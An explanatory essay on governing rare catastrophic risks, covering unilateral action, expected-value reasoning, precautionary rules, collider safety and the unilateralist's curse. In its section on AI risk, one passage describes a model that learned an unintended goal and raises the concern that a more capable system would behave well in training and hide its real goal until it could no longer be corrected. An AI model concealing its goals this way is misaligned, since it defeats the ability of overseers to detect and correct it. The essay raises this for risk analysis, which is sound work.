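# Governing low-probability catastrophic risks by unilateral action or coordinated response

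## What the problem is and why ordinary regulation does not settle it

Some technologies almost always work as intended, but a rare failure could harm a large part of humanity. For example, a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may run safely for decades and then let one escape. Governing such risks means deciding how much risk is acceptable. It also means deciding who may take the risk, because a single government, company or laboratory can often act alone and put everyone in danger.

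### The basic terms

A *catastrophic risk* is a chance, often small, of harm on a global or civilisational scale. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, uses the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, as a marker, though it describes the figure as arbitrary. Some researchers have proposed 25%. The same briefing puts deaths from COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million, far below either threshold. The definition in the U.S. Code (2022) gives no number and covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An *existential risk* is narrower. In the American statute it means human extinction, while Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) also includes outcomes that would permanently and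 drastically curtail humanity's potential.

*Tail risk* is the part of a risk that lies in rare and extreme outcomes. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, note that catastrophes tend to have "fat-tailed" distributions, meaning that a new one may be far larger than any before it. Human height has a thin tail, so the tallest person in a city is not ten times as tall as the average. But one epidemic can kill more people than all the others in a century combined. An average over past years can therefore miss most of the risk.

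*Unilateral action* is a decision that one actor makes without the consent of others affected by it. The actor may be a state, a company or a single research group. A *coordinated response* is action or restraint that several actors have agreed on, with or without a binding treaty. *Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others, and people judge it by consent, fair procedure, competence and accountability. An actor can have the power to decide, and even decide correctly, without having that right.

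### Four ways of acting alone

One actor can start a project that puts everyone at risk. Before the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and a small group weighed that chance on behalf of everyone alive. Physicists now know that the explosion could not have done so. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time.

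An actor can also release dangerous information, which takes little more than one willing publisher, even if others refuse. In January 2018 David Evans of the University of Alberta and colleagues published a method for building the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect humans, but its relative smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a World Health Organization (WHO) campaign eradicated it. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that the paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox from scratch. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) called the concern valid but saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning. Publication did not require anyone to settle that disagreement first. Several scientists wrote to the publisher to object, the publisher's internal committee reviewed the paper,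 and publication went ahead.

A third possibility is to use force against someone else's project. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed a nuclear research centre in Iraq that Israel feared would help Iraq build a nuclear weapon. This was preventive force, which is used against a feared threat that is not imminent. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It noted that Iraq had accepted international safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An attacker may sincerely believe that it is making the world safer, but everyone else, including the people it bombs, bears the consequences of its judgement.

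Finally, an actor can stop its own project without waiting for anyone else. On 25 November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, a decision that a U.S. State Department history describes as unilateral. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, explained that biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences." In the same speech he backed a British draft treaty against biological weapons, which until then only Canada had supported, so a unilateral step can also be a move towards agreement. Stopping is often harmless, but it can also affect others, such as allies who relied on a weapon or patients who would have gained from a line of research.

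When any one of many actors can start a project, it will tend to go ahead too often, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

### Why learning from accidents fails

Many safety rules were written after something went wrong. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, a regulator changes a rule, and later aircraft do not crash for that reason. Bostrom observes that human attitudes to danger developed in much the same way, through repeated experience of epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial disasters such as Bhopal. He concludes that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" when a disaster ends the species, because nobody is left to adjust.

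People can learn from a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. The survivors of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would learn a good deal from it, but 800 million people would have died, and no regulator could plan on learning that way.

A failure can also be irreversible without being enormous. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia for hunting, expecting little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large stretches of farmland, and Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of one person's decision harming a continent. Viruses multiply too, and people can copy software without limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight AI model, whose internal parameters anyone can download,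 once its developer has released it.

Societies routinely face uncertain risks and handle them tolerably well by trying things and correcting course. Rare catastrophes do not allow this kind of learning from experience, and Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that this is the best justification for acting against them ahead of time. Wiener also offers reasons why people neglect these risks: they judge danger by the examples they can recall, and here there are none; their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims; and legal penalties deter too little. One result is that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more than experts about familiar hazards.

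Stauffer and colleagues sensibly recommend studying smaller disasters, such as Ebola and COVID-19, to see how harm spreads from one system to another and where someone could have interrupted it. These cases help us understand how a catastrophe would unfold, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely one is.

Regulators need data to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and they have little. Nuclear power has one of the better records of any hazardous technology. According to a letter in the review Inference, which uses figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reactors worldwide had accumulated 16,097 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2014, with one core-damage accident for every 3,219 of them. The five accidents were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. With so few events, the ordinary statistical margin of error runs from about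 one accident in 1,400 reactor-years to one in 9,900, a sevenfold range. The three at Fukushima also had a common cause, so arguably they should count as one, which would reduce the total to three. The same letter quotes a claim that the best operating plants have a core-damage frequency of about one in a million years. Confirming that from experience alone would take some three million reactor-years without an accident, or nearly seven thousand years with about 440 reactors running.

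Engineers make up for the shortage of accident data by calculation. They list the sequences of failures that could end in a meltdown, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the numbers. The result leaves out any sequence missing from the list. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk, sorts possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but never seen, and those that have happened. Accident statistics cover only the last group. The paper proposes repeatedly writing scenarios and estimating their losses, so that fewer disasters remain unimagined.

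Missing data do not always prevent a careful estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers competently price rare dangers they have recognised, including reactor core damage and pandemic deaths, but that dangers nobody had considered, such as the scale of the September 2001 attacks, took them by surprise. However, the evidence for their competence is that they have stayed profitable on the recognised risks, and an insurer that charged far too little for a disaster that has not yet happened would also look profitable.

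When a technology develops quickly, even the limited evidence about its risks comes late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### How small chances add up

Suppose that an activity has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

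1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 0.1% a year, which sounds negligible, the chance over a century is about 9.5%.

| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

Small risks also accumulate across actors. If fifty laboratories each run a 0.01% annual risk of catastrophe, each could truthfully describe its own work as very safe, but over fifty years (2,500 laboratory-years) the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22%.

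A long period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An annual risk of 0.1% leaves about a 90% chance of a century without catastrophe, and an annual risk of 0.01% leaves about a 99% chance. After an uneventful century, an observer could hardly tell which figure was correct, although one is ten times the other.

The formula fits dangers that recur, such as laboratory accidents and false alarms, but not risks that depend on a single unknown fact. Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere was such a fact, so after the first test, a second bomb of the same design added nothing to that particular risk. The formula also assumes that *p* is constant. If a yearly risk of 0.1% halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2%. The total therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is reducing the yearly risk.

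### Harm that crosses borders

Regulators answer to the people of one territory, or sometimes to one institution. The horsepox group reported that it had approval from the University of Alberta's biosafety officers and complied with the Canadian standard. But such rules are meant mainly to protect laboratory workers and their neighbours from infection, and Inglesby argued that the main danger was the published method, which put the whole world at risk. The WHO committee that oversees smallpox research heard of the work only after it was completed, even though Evans was a member.

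Those who run such risks also have reasons to take too little care. Lipsitch (2016) argued that an actor can rationally treat an unpredictable risk as smaller than it is. A company worth a billion dollars can lose at most a billion, however much harm it does to others, and a competitor that skips precautions saves money every year that nothing goes wrong. Regulation or compulsory insurance can correct this within one country, but there is usually no one to impose either across countries. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the existing arrangements in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* and found them fragmented, with no central body that could foresee such risks or coordinate a response.

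### Five cases and the question of speed

Five technologies show the problem in different forms. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with sulphate particles, and one determined state might be able to do this for everyone. Only a few states have space agencies capable of deflecting an asteroid from a collision course with the Earth, though a UN committee gives other countries some say. Dangerous biology includes both weapons and well-meant research that could start a pandemic, and the treaty against biological weapons has no agreed system for checking that countries comply. A few governments could start a nuclear war, and the smoke from it could block sunlight and disrupt food production across the world. A small number of companies develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their safety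 measures are still largely voluntary.

In all five, there may not be enough time to reach agreement. Bostrom held that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to take countermeasures against a major existential risk. Cremer and Kemp distrust this reasoning. They argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to existential risk leaves room for "exceptional actions" in the name of humanity while resting on values that most people do not share. In *A system under stress*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2026, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape treat fairness and participation as practical requirements of legitimacy, which would presumably still apply in an emergency. If a catastrophe could arrive before the people it threatens have agreed on what to do, may one actor decide for them, and what would give it the right?

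## How much precaution a small probability justifies

Economists usually value a precaution by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100, so removing that risk is worth about $100. This method gives surprising results when applied to catastrophes, and much of the debate is about whether to accept them.

### The expected-value argument

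The argument's first premise is that people can compare very different harms, such as flooded houses and mass deaths, on one scale. The second is that removing a probability *p* of a loss *L* is worth at least *p* × *L*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the second premise holds whether people are neutral about risk or averse to it, since risk-averse people would value the removal more. The last two premises are that no probability is small enough to count as zero and that some losses are immense. It follows that a tiny chance of an immense loss can matter more than a likely small one.

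*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites the American judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. By that estimate, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $600 million, while removing a 50% chance of a $1 billion flood would be worth $500 million. A government that could afford only one of these should remove the extinction risk, even though extinction would almost certainly not have happened anyway. If its money would only halve the extinction risk, the benefit falls to $300 million and the flood should come first.

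The result also depends on how much weight people give to the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a $600 trillion loss a century from now counts as about $31 trillion today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a discount rate of zero in its main calculation, so that all generations count equally. It finds large benefits from halving the risk of man-made catastrophe over the next hundred years, but the benefits shrink as the discount rate rises.

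### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An expected-value calculation needs a probability for every size of loss, including sizes that nobody has seen. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some risks the calculation breaks down here. He asked how much people today should give up to secure one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. An extra unit is worth far more to someone who is starving, so the answer depends on how poor the future might be. In the standard formula, the value of the extra unit is proportional to

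*C*^(−*η*)

where *C* is future consumption as a share of today's and *η* measures aversion to risk. With *η* = 2, the value Weitzman used, a fall to a tenth of today's consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. A fall to a hundredth makes it 10,000 times as valuable.

To find the average value of an extra unit of future consumption, an economist weights its value in each possible future by that future's probability. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the economist knows the curve's width. As consumption falls toward zero, its probability then shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit grows, so the average is finite. But in practice the economist has to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks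 almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. Its probabilities shrink too slowly to offset the growing value of an extra unit, so the average is infinite. More data make the tails thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

Weitzman set a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of civilisation's end. Under his dismal theorem, as this value rises without limit, so does the amount worth giving up today, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has. If the value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the recommended spending can depend heavily on it.

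In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions, one of which is that people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Society would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even at 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus thought it more realistic that people tolerate a tiny chance of catastrophe when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

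The other assumption is that the tail is fat enough. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and measured how quickly falls became rarer as they got larger. He calculated that with tails like these, the theorem would hold only if *η* were at least about 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe. This evidence is useful, but every country in the sample could trade with or get help from a world that was still functioning, so national collapses may be weak evidence about a global one. Nordhaus also noted that the theorem includes no policies. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are no reason to prefer one policy to another.

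Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He cared much more about the basic idea than its mathematical form, and he pointed out that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate model. An analyst can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they cut it. Nordhaus seems right that the theorem does not oblige anyone to pay an unlimited price, but Weitzman is also right that treating a small, imprecise probability as exactly zero is a choice that needs a defence.

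### When tiny probabilities take over

If decisions depend only on probability times loss, a large enough imagined loss can outweigh any real one. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In a version called Pascal's mugging, anyone could block any activity just by claiming that it might end humanity.

Phillips-Robins explains why the problem is hard to dismiss. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is better than saving one person for certain. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. After enough of these trades, the result is a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit, and anyone who rejects that gamble has to say which trade was the mistake.

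Bigger claims usually deserve less belief. A claim that a regulation will save ten lives may be plausible, while a claim that it will save billions suggests an error. If credibility falls faster than the claimed benefit rises, the bigger claim implies a smaller expected benefit. Ord and colleagues add that some tiny risks cancel out. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but nobody can describe how, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The risks of a virus experiment don't cancel out in this way, because people know how a virus could escape and spread.

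The largest numbers in these arguments often come from counting everyone who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, leave those people out because they think voters would reject a policy that imposed extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in extinction risk. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

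Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of up to nine billion. On the estimates they use, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. If that is approximately right, the case for much more prevention does not depend on tiny probabilities or on concern for future generations. But more than half of the estimated risk comes from AI, for which the estimates are the most speculative.

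### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. Under the weak version, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment applies this rule only to cost-effective measures. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) similarly argues that policymakers should address AI's risks now, even though those risks are hard to quantify. Few people object to the weak version, but it does not specify which measures to take or how much to spend on them.

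*Maximin* is much stricter. Officials choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. Maximin would require a regulator to reject the drug, even though no drug can be absolutely safe.

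In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the rule adds little because eliminating the worst case already passes an ordinary cost-benefit test: the worst case is either fairly likely or bad enough to make up for being unlikely. The rule matters more in the other two, when the risk has a fat tail or when nobody can assign probabilities at all.

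Economists call the absence of usable probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Sunstein, in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, holds that it is real and may apply to AI. Phillips-Robins disagrees, because officials have to act or do nothing, and either choice implies a judgement about how likely the harm is. Someone who takes the New York subway evidently thinks an attack that day is very unlikely, even if they insist that nobody can put a number on it. This is a good argument that officials cannot avoid probabilities altogether. But the passenger's choice shows only that they think the risk is below some level, which may be too vague for a calculation.

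Sunstein proposed a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which was to take precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Both are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result. His third reason, that the probabilities may be unknown, is the only one that supports departing from the calculation.

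Research on dangerous viruses is a hard case for all these rules, because it might help stop the next pandemic or cause one. Sunstein wrote in *The Paralyzing Principle* that an attempt to take precautions against everything forbids every step, "including no step at all". The weak version allows officials to restrict the research before anyone proves it dangerous, but it also allows them to fund the research before anyone proves that a natural pandemic is coming. Maximin gives no clear answer, since a terrible pandemic remains possible whatever they do. Under the catastrophic-harm rule, they should guard against both dangers, but they still have to decide which is greater.

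An expected-value calculation gives an answer, but it depends on disputed numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme has a 0.01% chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, an expected 1,000 deaths a year. Natural pandemics of the same size have a 1% chance each year, an expected 100,000 deaths. The research is worth doing if it reduces the natural toll by 2%, which saves an expected 2,000 lives a year, but not if it reduces the toll by only 0.5%, which saves 500. Officials may also have better choices than allowing or banning the work, such as requiring safer laboratories or developing vaccines by less dangerous methods.

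### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A laboratory might respond that it has calculated its risk carefully and found it to be one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it assumes that the laboratory's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

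Here P(*X* | *A*) is the laboratory's figure, one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the laboratory's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

It is not especially pessimistic to assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Errors can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it to a case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their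 model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The main example is the risk from particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars we can see. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

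Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. Such a disaster would leave nobody alive to observe it where it happened, so the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A flaw in a safety argument is a reason to check the argument again, but does not by itself show that the activity is dangerous.

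At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main fear was that collisions might create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a probability below 10^(−40) at an Oxford conference, though physicists never published a figure. The chance that the physics is wrong must be far larger than that.

Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a probability of disaster of about 1.5 in ten million. To stay within that limit, even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They admitted that nobody knows the chance of disaster given an error, and this is the weakest part of their argument. A physicist might reasonably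 put it far lower, but would need to explain why.

The LHC's safety analysis relied on three arguments. The first was that small black holes should decay almost at once. The second was that any that survived could be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge quickly, which physicists think unlikely. The third was that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend independent checks, including a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger. Such checks matter most when the people who calculate the risk also want to run the experiment.

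### American agencies and courts

American courts have rarely examined such calculations closely. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii ruled that it lacked jurisdiction over a suit to stop the LHC and dismissed it without deciding whether the collider was safe. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. In 1983, for instance, it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license power plants on the assumption that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation.

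Agencies generally have to show that the benefits of a major regulation justify its costs, following White House guidance called Circular A-4. Yet in 2022 Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory assessment that tried to put a value on reducing the risk of pandemics, bioterrorism or hostile AI. Some climate models the government used left out extreme warming, and some agencies ignored any risk below a fixed probability.

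Phillips-Robins proposed that agencies keep cost-benefit analysis but stop discarding risks just because they fall below a threshold. Under this proposal, an agency should also make a convincing case in words when the result depends on a very small chance of an enormous loss. This seems sensible because, in the virus example, the calculation shows which assumptions matter, and a written case would have to justify them.

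### Is the probability low for AI?

Researchers who study frontier AI disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is small. Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates, including Ord's, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's and one from a survey of machine-learning researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a range of 10 to 20%, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, published in September 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. They call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book about superhuman AI.

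| Who | What they estimate | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toby Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years | 10% |
| Joseph Carlsmith (2021) | Existential catastrophe from AI before 2070 | More than 10% |
| Machine-learning researchers (2022 survey) | Human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI ends humanity within 30 years | 10–20% |
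| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI kills everyone, if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI | Overwhelmingly likely |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions being answered. AI systems could take control permanently without killing everyone, so an estimate of extinction should be lower than an estimate of all existential catastrophes. Ord's 10% also combines a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within the century with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who is sure it will arrive soon, but otherwise agrees with Ord, should estimate the risk at 20%. The estimates from 2020 to 2022 predate much of the recent progress in AI, so their assumptions about timing may be out of date.

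People also disagree about whether developers can control what an AI system tries to do. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the model still went to the right, which suggested that it had learned a goal they hadn't intended. Developers can easily correct such a model, but pessimists worry that a much more capable system would behave well in training and hide its real goal until nobody could correct it. People who expect developers to notice and fix the problem first will give a much lower estimate of the risk.

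Moderate differences of this kind can produce a large difference in overall risk. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four independent safeguards to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 66%. The survey figures deserve some caution, because researchers' answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording.

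The estimates can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but someone still had to decide whether to launch. The paper also argues that Pascal's mugging is no objection to taking AI risk seriously, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

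The possibility of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%, but it should raise a one-in-a-million estimate and lower one close to certainty, so people at either extreme need an exceptionally reliable argument. On Posner's figure, removing a 5% chance of extinction would be worth $30 trillion, which is 50,000 times the value of removing a one-in-a-million chance. How much precaution is justified therefore depends largely on whose estimate the decision-maker uses.

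## Why the most optimistic actor decides for everyone

If only one body can take a risk, the decision depends on its own estimate of whether the risk is worthwhile. If several can act separately, the project goes ahead as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues imagine well-meaning vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people build defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

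### The model

Suppose *N* actors can each start a project, and each wants to start it only if it would do more good than harm. None of them knows the project's true value, *V\**. Each actor's estimate is *V\** plus an independent random error, and an actor goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

If the project is harmful, *V\** is negative, and an actor goes ahead only if the error is larger than −*V\**. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. One actor then holds back with probability *F*(−*V\**), and all of them hold back with probability *F*(−*V\**)^*N*. The probability that at least one goes ahead is

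*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*

Suppose that the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that *V\** = −1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error of judgement. *F*(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor would go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84^4, or about 50%.

| Number of actors | Slightly harmful (*V\** = −0.5) | Harmful (*V\** = −1) | Very harmful (*V\** = −2) |
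| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

As the number of actors grows, the chance that at least one mistakenly goes ahead with a harmful project approaches 100%, unless there is some limit on how wrong anyone can be. Good projects usually still go ahead. If *V\** = +1 and there are five actors, the project is abandoned only if all five are too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 times. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a hopeful case of this kind: if a single state found a way to keep advanced AI aligned with human intentions and shared it, other states would probably adopt it.

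The problem arises because a single "yes" is enough, even though each actor in the model is as likely to guess too low as too high. Selfish actors would make it worse, because some would start projects they knew were bad for everyone else. Actors can also disagree about what they want rather than about the facts. The "free driver", for example, wants the most of a cheap intervention and so sets its level for everyone.

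### Auctions and juries

Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the one with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. The likely overestimate grows with the number of bidders. In the model above, the most optimistic of five actors overestimates the project's value by about 1.2 on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by about 1.9. Either error is enough to make a project worth −1 look worthwhile. Unlike a bidder who overpays and loses its own money, an actor who wrongly starts a dangerous project also harms other people.

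Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. Five actors deciding by majority vote would approve the project worth −1 about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any of them could start it alone. They have the same information and make the same errors in both cases.

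### When any one actor can say no

If a project instead needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic actor decides, and good projects fail too often. For a project worth +1, the chance that at least one actor wrongly objects is again 58% with five actors, and rises to 97% with twenty.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one can start it | 58% | 0.01% |
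| One named actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Vetoes also serve national interests, so the 58% only illustrates how often even five well-meaning members would block something useful.

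Unanimity can still be a good rule. Suppose that each of the five actors is wrong 16% of the time, that good and bad projects are equally common, and that a bad project does *k* times as much harm as a good one does good. Unanimity then gives better results than a majority vote once *k* is above about 18. For an experiment that could start a pandemic, the ratio could easily be higher than that. But a unanimity rule is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. If the proposal is a safety treaty, any one actor can block it, and the dangerous activity then continues by default.

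### How actors could correct for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* and suggest several ways to follow it. Under this principle, actors who can each start or block a project alone should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often or too rarely.

The most obvious remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Real people start from different beliefs and often still disagree after a thorough briefing. Sharing can also be slow, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as in the airborne HIV example.

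An actor who cannot consult the others can still set a higher threshold for acting. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because winning probably means they guessed too high. An actor considering a dangerous project can reason in the same way. The actor's choice matters only if everyone else has decided against the project, since otherwise someone will start it anyway. The others' refusal is evidence that the project is a bad idea, so the actor should judge it on the assumption that nobody else would start it.

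Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which projects' true values and actors' errors both follow a standard normal distribution, and everyone uses the same threshold. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for one above 1. Raising the threshold from zero to 1 reduces the chance that any of four actors starts a project worth −1 from 50% to about 9%. It also increases the chance that all four pass up a project worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

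The calculation depends on the number of actors, which the actors themselves may not know. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He guessed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but he could hardly have counted the ones who were keeping quiet. He kept quiet too until war broke out, then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. This set off the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues accept that exact calculation will usually be impractical, but the general advice to be more cautious when more people could act is fairly easy to follow.

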